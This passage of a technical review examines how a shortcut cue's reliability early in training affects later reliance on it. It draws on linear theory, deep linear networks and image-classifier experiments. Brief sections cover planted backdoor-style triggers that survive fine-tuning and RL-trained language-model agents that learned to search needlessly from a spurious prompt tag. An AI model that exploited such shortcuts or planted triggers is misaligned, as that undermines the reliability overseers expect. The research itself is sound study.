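This effect requires the shared error. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) applies classical learning theory to the memory updates of linear transformers and compares an error-correcting rule with a Hebbian rule. The Hebbian rule strengthens the link between a cue and an outcome by a fixed amount each time they are paired, and it produces no blocking. Under the error-correcting rule, *n* earlier pairings at learning rate α reduce later learning about the new cue by a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 57 percent for eight pairings at a rate of 0.1.

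### Which early weights survive

The results for squared loss follow from one geometric rule. When more than one choice of weights fits the data perfectly, gradient descent on a linear model converges to the one closest to its starting weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes this for models trained on a sequence of tasks, where training on each task in effect projects the current weights onto the set of solutions for that task. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same description to study forgetting.

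The two-weight model's solutions can be plotted on a plane, with the cue's weight on one axis and the core feature's weight on the other. When the cue is reliable, the solutions form a sloping line where three times the cue's weight plus the core weight equals 1. When the cue is absent, they form a line where the core weight is 1 and the cue's weight can take any value. In both cases, the starting point determines where on the line training ends. When the cue is decorrelated, there is only one solution, so training ends at the same weights regardless of earlier history.

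The same reasoning applies to models with thousands of inputs. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, point out that the gradient for one example in a linear classifier is always a multiple of that example's input:

$$\nabla \ell = \bigl(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y\bigr)\,x,$$

where σ converts the output to a probability and *y* is now 0 or 1. Every update is therefore a combination of the inputs in the later data. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the span of the data. If an early stage has given the classifier a large weight in a direction at right angles to this span, no amount of later training on those data will change it.

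A small later dataset leaves many such directions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and 1,000 images can span at most 1,000 dimensions. Training on those images therefore leaves the weights unchanged in at least 2,072 directions. A texture that never appears in the later images may lie partly or wholly in those directions, and later training can correct only the part inside the span. The exact argument does not apply to image classifiers with multiple layers, but Salman and colleagues found that planted cues also survived fine-tuning in them.

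The argument assumes that only the data changes the weights. Many training methods add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-weight model, weight decay would slowly remove the leftover weight on the cue, even without conflicting examples.

### A loss that never reaches zero

Squared loss penalizes outputs above the target, which makes early protection look more permanent than it is for most classifiers. Suppose a reliable cue disappears and later returns, again fully reliable. The output on a matched example is then 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Training removes the excess of 0.9, mostly from the cue, and ends at *c*₁ = 0.09 and *c*₂ = 0.91. The cue would lose most of its influence, despite being perfectly reliable, because the output was too large.

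Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the output for the correct label grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed this loss for linear models trained on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. No finite weights minimise the loss. From any starting point, with a small enough learning rate, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and their direction approaches the max-margin solution, the rule that keeps the greatest distance from the closest examples. For the two-weight model with a reliable cue, the max-margin solution gives the cue 90 percent of the output, so the cue will eventually decide the prediction when it conflicts with the core feature, even if the model learned the core feature thoroughly beforehand.

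The time this takes can be calculated exactly for the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy late in training. The remaining error in the equations becomes *e*^(−(*c*₁+*c*₂)), which shrinks but never reaches zero. The cue still accounts for nine-tenths of new growth, and it overtakes the core feature when the total output reaches 2.25 times the value of *c*₂ at the switch. The table assumes an early stage in which the cue is absent.

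| Core contribution at the switch | Length of the early stage | Later time until the cue wins conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 54 | 805 |
| 6 | 402 | 72,900 |

An early stage about 230 times as long therefore delays the cue's takeover for about 100,000 times as long. The protection is temporary in principle, but it could outlast any realistic training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in such cases as a growing weight vector that slowly rotates towards its final direction. Soudry and colleagues note that this final direction changes under Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

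Slow rotation can also preserve a cue that the final solution does not use. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers with a perfect core feature and a cue of constant reliability *p* < 1. In the simplest case, where each feature is a single number, the max-margin solution ignores the cue. Early in training, however, the cue gains weight for the same reason as in the XOR network, and by the time the model could correct this, the gradients are small. The ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln *t*, multiplied by a factor that grows with the cue's reliability. Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

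Nagarajan and colleagues tested for this effect in neural networks. They made two versions of each image, one with a matching cue and one with a conflicting cue, and duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates add no new points for the classifier to separate, so they leave the max-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained with them still relied more on the cue, on both handwritten digits and photographs with a coloured line. This supports the idea that a cue learned during training can persist without being part of the eventual solution. However, the cue's reliability stayed constant in each run, and the experiment did not isolate the early epochs.

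The order of training stages matters less when the stages alternate. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, trained a linear classifier for a fixed number of steps on each of several tasks and repeated the cycle. If one rule can solve all the tasks, the classifier approaches the max-margin solution for the combined data from any starting point. The amount it forgets within a cycle shrinks almost as the inverse square of the number of cycles. In the two-weight example, if training cycles between a reliable and a decorrelated cue, the combined data include conflicting examples. The solution for those data ignores the cue, so which stage came first makes no difference in the long run.

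### How depth enlarges a head start

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no other operation between them. Its output is a linear function of the input, but the weights in one layer affect how fast the others learn. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, used such networks to look for the simplest system with a critical period. Their network has two parallel pathways whose outputs are added, a design from Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. The pathways' inputs can represent two eyes, or one can contain the cue and the other the core feature.

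Under suitable starting conditions, the equations separate into one problem for each feature in the data. Let *k*ₐ and *k*_b be the two pathways' contributions to a feature of strength *s*. In the balanced case, the *D* layers of a pathway have the same weight *w* for that feature, so *k* = *w*ᴰ. The gradient for one layer is the error multiplied by the weights of the other *D* − 1 layers, and the change in *k* adds up the effects of all *D* layers:

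$$\frac{dk_a}{dt} = D\,k_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s - k_a - k_b),$$

with the same equation for *k*_b. With one layer, only the remaining error affects the speed of learning. In a deeper pathway, the speed also depends on how much the pathway has already learned.

Suppose pathway A starts at 0.01 and pathway B at 0.001, and the target is 1. The final shares then depend strongly on depth.

| Layers *D* | Growth proportional to | Final share of A | Final share of B |
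|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | *k* × error | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | *k*^(4/3) × error | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 4 | *k*^(3/2) × error | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With one layer, A keeps its lead of 0.009, which is negligible by the end of training. With two layers, the ratio stays at ten to one. With three or more, the ratio grows, and the network ends up relying almost entirely on A.

A small difference in the random initial weights can create such a lead. Shi and colleagues showed that infinitely wide networks would divide each feature evenly between the pathways, while chance differences in finite networks make the split uneven, especially in deeper networks. Timing can also create a lead. If two-layer pathways both start at 0.001 and B cannot learn until A reaches 0.01, B misses only about the first third of the time A needs to reach half the target. A brief advantage early in training,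 long before the network performs well, is therefore enough to create a lead.

Depth also slows recovery. Suppose A carries the cue and B the core feature, with inputs of equal size, and the cue becomes decorrelated after A has become dominant. Training on the decorrelated data still leads to the correct solution, but B must grow from the small share it has left. In a two-layer network, B reaches half the target after 1.2 units of time, about half of the 2.3 that A originally needed. In a three-layer network, B takes 5.5 units, compared with 3.8 for A.

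### Early, middle and late deficits

Kleinman and colleagues trained a network with four layers per pathway on a task with eight features of different strengths. They blocked learning in pathway B for 150 epochs, beginning at epoch 0, 400 or 750. The block at epoch 0 led pathway A to learn all eight features, and B did not catch up after the block ended. When the block began at epoch 400, the pathways already shared the four strongest features equally and continued to do so, but only A learned the four weaker ones. The block that began at epoch 750 had a negligible effect.

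In this experiment, the critical period for a feature ends when the network has learned that feature. The network learns strong features first, so a block that comes too late to affect them can still affect weaker ones. The learning rate stayed constant at 0.01, so a change in learning rate can't explain the result.

Another simulation shows that B's failure to learn comes from competition with A. Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning the second-strongest feature. B later learned only that feature. They modelled the simulation on experiments by Guillery (1972), who covered one eye of young animals and damaged a small area of the other eye's retina. The covered eye later developed normal function only in the part of the visual field that corresponded to the damage.

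In numerical solutions of the equations from 100 different starting points, a block in the first 15 epochs shifted the final shares towards the open pathway. As expected, the shift was much larger in deeper networks. A block from epoch 100 to 115 changed little. Three-layer networks with common nonlinear units behaved similarly, except that with ReLU units, a block in the middle of training also slightly affected features that the network had partly learned.

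The block froze B's weights while B's output still counted towards the answer, so A only had to supply the missing part. Every input stayed as reliable as before, so the block tests the effect of a head start rather than that of an unreliable cue. The network learned the same overall function in all three cases, so ordinary test accuracy would show no difference between them, but a conflict test that fed different information to the two pathways would.

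The race depends on how training begins. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that one pathway wins completely only if it finishes learning before the other has properly begun. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) finds race-like learning when the initial weights are small. With large initial weights, the error falls quickly and smoothly rather than in the stage-like drops typical of a race.

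The equations also assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that the loss curves more sharply around the solution when one pathway carries a whole feature than when the pathways share it. A large learning rate makes training oscillate across this sharp minimum, which moves part of the feature to the other pathway. For two three-layer pathways and a target of 1, their formulas imply that this starts at a learning rate of about 0.67 and can produce an equal split at about 0.84. They saw the same rebalancing in small nonlinear networks. High learning rates may therefore undo a head start even when fitting the data does not require it.

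### When enough later data remove the trace

In the two-pathway network, training history changes how much the weights in each pathway contribute, but not the overall function the network computes. To study effects on the function, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network must fill in the missing entries of a table. For example, a recommendation system may have only some of each user's ratings and need to predict the rest.

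Their tables had 100 rows and 100 columns, and their rank was low. A table of rank 5 is the sum of five patterns, each built from one list of row values and one list of column values. The network represented the table as a product of *D* matrices and trained on the known entries. A deep network that starts from small weights tends to find a low-rank table, which usually fills in the missing entries well. Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network on a table of rank 10, then switched to one of rank 5 and continued for 30,000 epochs.

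With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table had a lasting effect. If the switch came by about epoch 10,000, before the network had learned many of the old patterns, the network still found a low-rank solution. If the switch came later, the network fitted the new entries but kept remnants of the old patterns, and it predicted the missing entries less accurately. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the first table had no lasting effect. With 4,000, the network ended with exactly five patterns regardless of when the switch came.

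A count of free parameters suggests why. A 100-by-100 table of rank *r* has *r*(200 − *r*) independent values, which is 975 for rank 5, 1,900 for rank 10 and 2,079 for rank 11. About eleven patterns are therefore enough to fit 2,000 arbitrary entries, so a network that already contains ten old patterns is close to many wrong solutions. Fitting 4,000 arbitrary entries would take about 23 patterns. The count is only suggestive, but it agrees with the rule from the two-weight model that early history has a lasting effect when the network can still reach other solutions that fit the later data.

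The relation between the early and final tasks also mattered. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did not harm later learning of the rank-5 table. In another experiment, the network first saw only 1,000 entries of the final table, then more. Longer early training did lasting damage when the final number of entries was 1,250 or 1,500, but not when it was much larger. Incomplete early data can therefore harm later learning even if every entry is correct.

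Deeper networks were more sensitive to the first table. A one-layer network showed no effect, but only because it could not learn the missing entries. In a one-layer network, each entry of the table is a separate weight, and training changes only the weights for known entries. The missing entries kept their random initial values, so the network's predictions for them were equally poor with or without the first task. When trained from scratch on the rank-5 table, the one-layer network had an average squared error of 0.795 per entry, compared with 0.053 for two layers and 0.0001 for three. Depth let the network infer the missing entries from the known ones, and also let the first task influence them.

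### What the model leaves out

The two-weight model takes the core feature as an input that is already computed. An image classifier has to learn to represent shape from pixels, and the cue can interfere with that learning, much as a strong cue suppressed core learning in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network. In the two-weight model, introducing a reliable cue never lowers *c*₂, which rises from 0.3 to 0.37, but a real network could lose part of what it had learned about shape.

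The two-weight model also cannot memorise individual examples. A large network can memorise a few conflicting images, which reduces its error without improving its use of the core feature. The two-weight model can fit a conflicting example only by relying less on the cue or more on the core feature. A few conflicting examples may therefore correct a shortcut more effectively in this model than in a large network.

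The model's most important limitation is that it cannot explain why an image classifier might keep following a cue through long training on decorrelated data. In the linear examples, a decorrelated cue always loses its influence in the end. Kleinman and colleagues (2022) likewise found that deep linear networks eventually discarded a poor early solution, but ordinary nonlinear image networks with two inputs did not. They attribute this to the shape of the loss in nonlinear networks, where training can settle into a suboptimal solution. If a classifier keeps following the cue, the cause must lie in the nonlinear network or its training procedure.

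## Experiments that vary a cue's reliability in early training

Park and colleagues studied early cue reliability in nonlinear image networks, using simple shapes, handwritten digits and photographs with added textures. They tested what they call the early cue-precision hypothesis, which holds that a network will depend less on a shortcut cue if the cue does not predict the label too well while the network is forming its decision rule. The hypothesis implies that a texture can be visible throughout early training and do little harm if it points to the wrong label often enough. The idea came partly from research on whether people who are blind from birth are less prone to schizophrenia, although the experiments do not model blindness or any illness.

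The evidence for such an effect is whatever difference remains after the networks have gone through the same later stage.

### Shapes and digits

The first task had four shapes and four textures, and the network had to name the shape. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them. After normal training on data where texture was a strong cue, both networks mostly answered based on texture. The convolutional network did far better at naming the shape when it trained on random textures first.

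| Network and training | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Cue-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional, random textures first | 87.7% | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Transformer, normal | 100% | 3.8% | 93.7% |

Starting with random textures lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on matched images by less than two points. The gap between its matched and conflict accuracy shrank from 83.8 to 6.5 points, so a misleading texture now lowered its accuracy only slightly. The article's text gives no random-texture score for the transformer, but a curriculum that began with structural images raised its conflict accuracy to 64.3 percent.

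For the digits, Park and colleagues varied the texture's reliability early in training, then fine-tuned the networks on data biased towards the texture. They used a tiny convolutional network and a tiny network that applies attention to patches. The table gives results after one epoch of this fine-tuning.

| Early reliability *p* | Convolutional: conflict accuracy | Convolutional: cue choice | Patch attention: conflict accuracy | Patch attention: cue choice |
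|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.3% | 13.5% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 77.6% | not given | not given |
| 1.00 | 3.2% | 90.1% | 48.0% | 40.1% |

This is better evidence that early training has a lasting effect, because the last epoch was biased towards the texture in every case. Conflict accuracy differed between the lowest and highest early reliability by 60 percentage points in the convolutional network and 47 in the patch-attention network. The network's design also mattered, as the patch-attention network named the right digit on almost half of the conflict images even when the texture had been perfectly reliable in the early stage.

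The article does not state how many digit classes this experiment had, and its other tests used four or ten. Depending on the number of classes, the best networks started with a texture that was either uncorrelated with the digit or slightly informative, and the second would be more impressive. The fine-tuning was also short, at one epoch, and the article gives no digit scores after longer fine-tuning.

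### Photographs

The photograph experiment followed the networks for much longer. Park and colleagues overlaid a texture on each photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network and the standard 18-layer network ResNet18, with three random seeds each. The texture's reliability in the early stage differed between conditions, and all the networks then trained on data in which the texture strongly predicted the class. The table shows averages over the six networks in each condition, with conflict accuracy first and the cue-choice rate second.

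| Early reliability *p* | Before the biased stage | After 1 biased epoch | After 48 biased epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% / 29.0% | 1.7% / 94.1% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% | 0% / 100% |
| 1.00 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Before the biased stage, the cue-choice rate was within six percentage points of the texture's reliability, *p*, in every condition. It followed *p* much more closely than it followed the texture's information about the class, which is still only 0.13 bits at *p* = 0.25. The networks trained at *p* = 0.10 seem to have ignored the texture. They were wrong on 69.5 percent of conflict images and chose the texture's class on 6.8 percent, close to the 7.7 percent expected if their errors had fallen evenly on the nine wrong classes.

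A single biased epoch removed most of this advantage. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on every conflict image, whatever its early training had been. Accuracy on matched images was close to 100 percent by then, so anyone running an ordinary test would have thought fine-tuning had gone well. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with overlays from less than half to almost one and a half times the strength used in the main experiment. The early advantage again appeared and then quickly shrank, so the strength of the overlay does not explain the result.

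They conclude that low reliability early in training reduces or delays a network's reliance on a cue, but that developers should not treat it as "a one-time inoculation". In their view, developers need to control the cue's reliability throughout fine-tuning, or combine decorrelation with training objectives that preserve information about the object.

### How much of the early difference survives

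In the photograph table, only the column for one biased epoch can show an effect of history. The differences in the first column reflect what the networks had just trained on, and the last column shows no differences. After one biased epoch, the gap between networks from *p* = 0.10 and *p* = 1 had fallen from 93.2 to 17.3 points in cue choice and from 30.5 to 4.7 points in conflict accuracy. Early training therefore still had an effect, but less than a fifth of the original difference remained.

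Park and colleagues also summarise the end-to-end photograph runs with a single slope. Across the fine-tuning epochs, conflict accuracy fell by 0.057 for each unit of early reliability (95 percent confidence interval 0.025 to 0.094). Most of this slope appears to come from the test before the biased stage, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect. The published averages give a slope of about −0.33 for that test alone. If all seven test points count equally, it contributes −0.047 to the pooled slope, or about four-fifths. It accounts for nearly the same share of the slope for cue choice.

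The number of networks is also small. The paired tests gave significant results with 10,000 random permutations, but more permutations do not make up for having few networks, and seven tests on the same six networks are not independent evidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences before the biased stage. The 4.7-point difference that remained afterward is less certain, since the average combines two architectures and could come mostly from one of them. The article does not give the number of seeds for the shape and digit experiments.

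### Timing and total exposure

Even a difference that survives may not be due to timing. A network that starts at *p* = 1 has seen many more examples with a matching texture than one that starts at *p* = 0.10, and it has still seen more if only one epoch was biased. If each matching example added a little to the network's reliance on texture, regardless of when it came, the results would have the same direction.

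For photographs, the article reports no comparison with a network that started the biased stage from random weights. Such a comparison would help show whether the early stage at *p* = 0.10 protected the network, which chose the texture on 83 percent of conflict images after one epoch of the biased stage. If a new network reached the same rate after one epoch, the early stage would have given no protection and only postponed the first encounter with a reliable texture. If the new network instead chose the texture every time, the early stage would have slowed the uptake of the texture.

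The shape experiment included what Park and colleagues call a target-schedule control. The name suggests a check on the effect of the training schedule itself, but the text doesn't describe the control or give its score. It also doesn't state how long the networks trained on random textures or on the biased data that followed. The rise from 5.6 to 81.2 percent could therefore reflect when the reliable texture appeared in training, how much of it the network saw, or both.

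A cleaner design gives every network the same examples and changes only their order. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) describes such an experiment with language models and LCQMC, a dataset of Chinese question pairs. About 41 percent of the training examples contained words strongly associated with one label. The models saw these examples first, last or in random order.

When the examples with such words came first, the training loss fell faster than in random order, rose slightly once they ran out, and then fell again. When they came last, the loss fell slowly until the model reached them. The word cues were evidently easy to learn. But the order repeated in each epoch, so every model had seen all the examples by the end of the first epoch, and none had a separate early stage of training. The experiment held total exposure constant, as a test of timing should, but its loss curves don't show how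 much each order left a model relying on those words.

The equivalent experiment with photographs would train two networks on the same decorrelated and reliable batches in opposite orders, then give both the same third stage of training, as in Mutlu's experiments.

### Why the texture took over so quickly

The overwriting may have been fast because the photograph networks had learned little about the objects by the time of the switch. This is an inference, because Park and colleagues did not vary object learning separately. At *p* = 0.10, the networks named the right object on only 30.5 percent of conflict images, and on 62.7 percent their answer matched neither the object nor the texture. Their errors were therefore still large when the texture became reliable, and in the two-weight model large errors allow an easy cue to take over.

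The objects could be recognised under the texture, since classifiers fitted on frozen encoders, most of them pretrained, averaged 56.9 percent on the same kind of conflict image. A longer early stage, or a network that already recognises objects well, might therefore give more protection. The digit results support this, because networks that still scored 63.3 or 95.4 percent on conflicts after a biased epoch must have learned digit shapes well.

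The contrast between digits and photographs could also be due to the number of training updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas the scikit-learn digits dataset has 1,797 images in total. If the experiments used the full datasets and similar batch sizes, one epoch on the photographs involved nearly thirty times as many updates. The networks may have needed a similar number of updates in both tasks to come to rely mainly on the texture, and the digit experiment may have ended before reaching that number.

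It is also unclear whether conflict accuracy fell to 4.7 percent because the texture outweighed the object or because the network partly forgot the object. Testing with the texture removed would distinguish these explanations, but the article's text gives no such scores for the end-to-end runs. An experimenter could test the inference directly by holding early reliability at 0.10, stopping the early stage at several levels of object accuracy, and then giving every network the same number of biased updates.

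Better object learning might only delay reliance on the cue, as it does in linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss when the cue is large and perfectly reliable. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem doesn't establish whether the same is true of nonlinear networks, because the network they study hasn't learned the core feature beforehand.

### Overwriting with natural textures

An older experiment shows a similar kind of overwriting with a larger network and natural textures, which are part of the object, unlike an artificial overlay that the experimenter controls completely. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) redrew every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the object's outline, but its texture no longer helped to identify it. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network,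 on a mixture of stylised and original images for 45 epochs, then fine-tuned it on the originals for another 60.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports the shape bias of these networks, measured as usual by the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. The other columns give accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, a standardised error on corrupted images (lower is better), and a score for locating objects in a different set of photographs. These figures come from Geirhos and colleagues.

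| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Error on corrupted images | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.21 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 0.81 | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 0.35 | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then originals | 0.20 | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The final stage returned the shape bias to the level of the ordinary network, even though the stage's learning rate started at 0.01, a tenth of the usual initial rate. Some other benefits lasted. The network kept 2.9 of its 7.4 points of improvement on corrupted images, and its lead in object detection grew slightly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports that the network's score on stylised images fell from 91.0 percent before the final stage to 45.0 percent after it, which was still above the ordinary network's 37.1 percent.

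A single measure of shape preference can therefore return to its old value while other effects of training remain. It is less certain that the stylised images caused those effects, because the network also trained for longer in total, and the extra epochs on ordinary photographs could have contributed. The stylised stage also did not come early in training. Geirhos and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the network went from ordinary images to a mixture and back again. The experiment supports the overwriting result more than it tests whether early training is special.

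### When the later cue is only partly reliable

Every photograph network ended up choosing the texture on 100 percent of conflict images, so the conflict test could not detect any effect of earlier training. A later stage with a moderately reliable cue is more informative because networks can still differ afterward.

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) trained networks on successive tasks, each containing ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Within a task, half of the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale, so colour was a cue to the class. The researchers used seven levels of bias, from an even split of colour and greyscale images in each class to 99 percent of one type. They varied the bias of the first task and kept the bias of the second constant. To measure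 reliance on the cue, they took the images a network had classified correctly, switched each between colour and greyscale, and counted how many the network then misclassified.

A strongly biased first task increased reliance on colour in the second, and the increase was larger when colour was partly reliable there than when it was unrelated to the class. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning a bias once makes it easier to learn again. The result fits the early cue-precision hypothesis and comes from a different research group using a different cue. However, because the second task had new classes and its own final classifier, the experiment measured transfer between tasks rather than the effect of changing a cue's reliability within one task. The effect also depended on the data. With photographs of faces, where gender was the cue to whether a person was young, the first task's bias made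 no visible difference after plain fine-tuning on an unbiased second task.

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of total exposure. They trained networks on five tasks in sequence, kept the last one unbiased, and varied how many of the first four contained a colour bias. The networks relied more on colour in the last task when more of the earlier tasks were biased, so the amount of exposure matters. The training method penalised departures from what the network had learned before, and when the penalty was strong, a small number of biased tasks had little effect. They think the strong penalty kept the network from learning a bias that first appeared in the middle of the sequence. If so, this is an effect of timing that the training method created.

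The speed of overwriting may also depend on how reliable the later cue is. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied reliability in a very different setting, language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour instead of providing correct labels. The cue was an answer tag in the prompt that often appeared, during training, on tasks that called for a search tool. When at least 80 percent of the training examples with the tag involved search, the agents also began to search on mathematics problems that carried the tag. At 70 percent or below, this behaviour largely disappeared. Reliability did not change during training, so the experiment cannot show an effect of timing, and it is unknown whether other cues have a similar threshold. If the same holds for fine-tuning image classifiers, a later stage with a moderately reliable texture might erase much less of the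 early benefit than the nearly perfectly reliable texture did in the photograph experiment.

*Spurious Tool Use* also changed the agents' training objective while leaving the cue in place. It added a reward for using a tool only when the task required it, which reduced cue-driven searches to almost zero. Accuracy stayed the same or improved compared with training without the cue.

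## Whether reliance lasts after a reliable cue stops predicting the label

In the photograph experiments, a reliable texture quickly displaced what the networks had learned from an unreliable one. The reverse order, with the reliable cue first, tests whether a network drops a cue that it already relies on. In the two-weight model, the cue soon lost its influence if the later data decorrelated it from the label, but kept all of its influence if the later data omitted it. Most tests of this order on real networks come from transfer learning, in which a network trains on a large source dataset and then adapts to a target dataset, often a smaller one with different classes.

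### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

Salman and colleagues, who made the argument about the span of the later data, also tested whether a planted cue survives in image networks. They added a small yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They trained one 18-layer network on these images and another on the original ones. They then adapted both networks to new datasets in which the square never appeared, training only a new last layer in one version of the experiment and every layer in the other.

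Their measure of reliance is the attack success rate, a term from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data:

$$\text{ASR} = P\bigl(C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\bigr).$$

Here *C* is the classifier and *T* adds the square to an image. The rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once the square is added. A cue-choice rate would make little sense because many of the new tasks have no dog class to choose. A square can also cause errors by covering part of an object, so the evidence of inherited reliance is the gap between the two networks' rates.

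With frozen layers, the network trained with the square was more sensitive to it on all the target datasets tested. The gap was smaller but still present when all layers were trainable. That second result may depend on the architecture. When Salman and colleagues transferred several other networks to CIFAR-10 with all layers trainable, all seemed more robust to the square than the 18-layer network.

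They then added the square to the target data, spread evenly across the classes so that it no longer predicted the label. This corrected the network if all its layers could change, but some sensitivity to the square remained with frozen layers. This is likely because the square still alters many of the numbers a frozen encoder uses to describe the object, so a new last layer cannot ignore the square without losing information about the object.

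Salman and colleagues also varied how many dog photographs carried the square. More squares made the source network more sensitive to them, but there was no clear trend in how much of that sensitivity survived the transfer. They conclude that the strength of the correlation did not affect the final network. This is weaker evidence about reliability than it seems, because the square appeared only on dogs and was therefore always a reliable cue. The experiment varied how common the square was without testing one that sometimes appeared on other photographs.

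### People, tennis balls and faces

A yellow square is an unusual cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with natural ones. They trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats on everyday photographs from MS-COCO, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then trained it on 485 photographs of each animal without any people. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether its layers were frozen or trainable. However, this later stage lasted only 25 epochs in batches of 256, or about 100 updates.

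The tennis-ball test used a cue that networks learn from ordinary ImageNet, not one the researchers planted. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a round yellow shape. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and then pasted the shape onto the CIFAR-10 test images. The network's predictions became heavily skewed across the ten classes, while those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed almost uniform. A chain-link pattern and a hat had similar effects. A cue can therefore keep influencing a network after the class it predicted is gone, though it now pushes the network towards an unrelated class. A shortage of fine-tuning images cannot be the reason, because CIFAR-10 is not a small dataset.

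The results for faces are harder to reconcile with those for the square. The source task was to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The source data had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, so gender correctly predicted the age label for 80 percent of the faces. The three target datasets had 10,000 faces each, with equal numbers of young and old people within each gender. One had only women, another was 80 percent women and the third was half women.

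In every case, the network with biased source data was more sensitive to gender than the one with balanced source data, even when all layers could change. Gender is decorrelated in the two mixed datasets, so this result conflicts with the one for the square, where the network's reliance was successfully corrected. The short training time may explain the difference, since the networks received only about 200 updates at the listed settings of 20 epochs and a batch size of 1,024.

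### When later data overwrite an inherited cue

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one network to classify people in CelebA as men or women, and three control networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then finetuned every layer of all four networks to detect other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured reliance as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network judged to have it.

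With 1,024 later images, the gender-trained network showed a larger difference than all three controls on four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. By this measure, its early training made no difference on the other seven. The gap between the gender-trained network and a control closed at around 4,096 images for eye bags and around 512 for earrings. The count of four is therefore slightly uncertain, because the curves for earrings had already roughly met before 1,024 images.

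Inheritance was stronger when the attribute was more closely correlated with gender in the later data and when it was harder to learn than gender. Both effects were statistically significant in a regression with 22 observations, though their confidence intervals were wide. The second effect is consistent with the experiments on easy cues, where networks relied more on a shortcut when the core feature was difficult to learn.

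Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the later training data. In one test, women made up 20 percent of the people with eye bags, so the attribute was correlated with being a man. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, on 1,024 images with a different share of women among the people with eye bags. The AUC in the table measures how well the network separates people with and without the attribute, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

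| Women among people with eye bags in the later data | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the share from 20 to 40 percent removed most of the difference but slightly reduced performance. Reweighting the existing images also reduced the difference, but by less, leaving it at −0.17 at 40 percent. In a similar test with photographs of chairs, raising the share from 20 to 40 percent shrank the difference from −0.024 to −0.002 without lowering AUC.

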